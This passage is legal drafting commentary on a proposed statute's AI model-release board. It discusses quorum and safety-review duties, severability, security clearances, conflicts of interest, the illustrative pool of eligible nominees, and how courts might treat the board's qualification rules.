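> (i) The Board may approve the release of a model only if at least five members take part. Before the vote, a member with the experience described in (b) shall personally review the safety evaluation and report on it in writing. If no such member is serving, the chief safety officer shall do so.
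>
> (j) If a court holds any requirement in this section invalid, either entirely or as applied to a particular seat or nominee, the other requirements and the Board's powers remain in effect.

The definition of party membership drafted earlier would come after the cap. "A company that develops AI systems" also needs a definition, or a bank that builds its own chatbot might count as one.

The clearance line borrows from the U.S. Senate bill, which requires the Commerce Secretary to sponsor members for clearances after their appointment. This lets researchers without clearances join the board. The revised clause omits the bill's provision removing any member who is denied a clearance.

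It also departs from the bill on conflicts of interest. Warner's board would include people who work for AI companies, who would disclose their interests and recuse themselves from votes that directly and materially benefited them or their employers. That works for a board that gives general advice, but on a board that runs one developer, a rival's employee would have to sit out so many votes that the seat would be close to useless.

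The revised text should leave the President more choice. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the shorter experience requirement raises the starting pool from 10,000 to 15,000 people. If 60 percent are citizens, 9,000 remain, and the clearance step no longer applies. If four members already belong to the President's party, 4,500 remain. With a later deadline for selling shares and an exemption for diversified funds, perhaps half of those would accept, leaving 2,250, compared with 750 under the first draft.

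The severability sentence mentions particular seats and nominees so that a court can excuse the President from a requirement in an extreme case, such as an expert seat with almost no eligible candidates, without striking the requirement down for everyone. It also indicates that Congress would want the rest of the statute to stand if part of it fails, which is what courts try to determine in that situation. Because such a sentence creates only a presumption, each requirement has its own line that a court can remove without rewriting the others.

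Which parts of the clause survived would depend on the court. Under Taft's test the whole clause has a good chance, with the party cap most at risk. Under the middle reading, a court would probably strike down the cap and might strike down the experience rules too, since only one member has to conduct the safety review. A strict court would also strike down the citizenship rule. The nominees' public accounts, the duty to sell shares and the safety review should survive even then, but a President could fill all seven seats with allies who knew nothing about AI and leave the review to the chief safety officer. If Congress could not accept that, the clause's last line needs an exception like the one suggested earlier for the party cap. It would suspend the power to approve releases if courts struck down both the cap and the AI experience rule.
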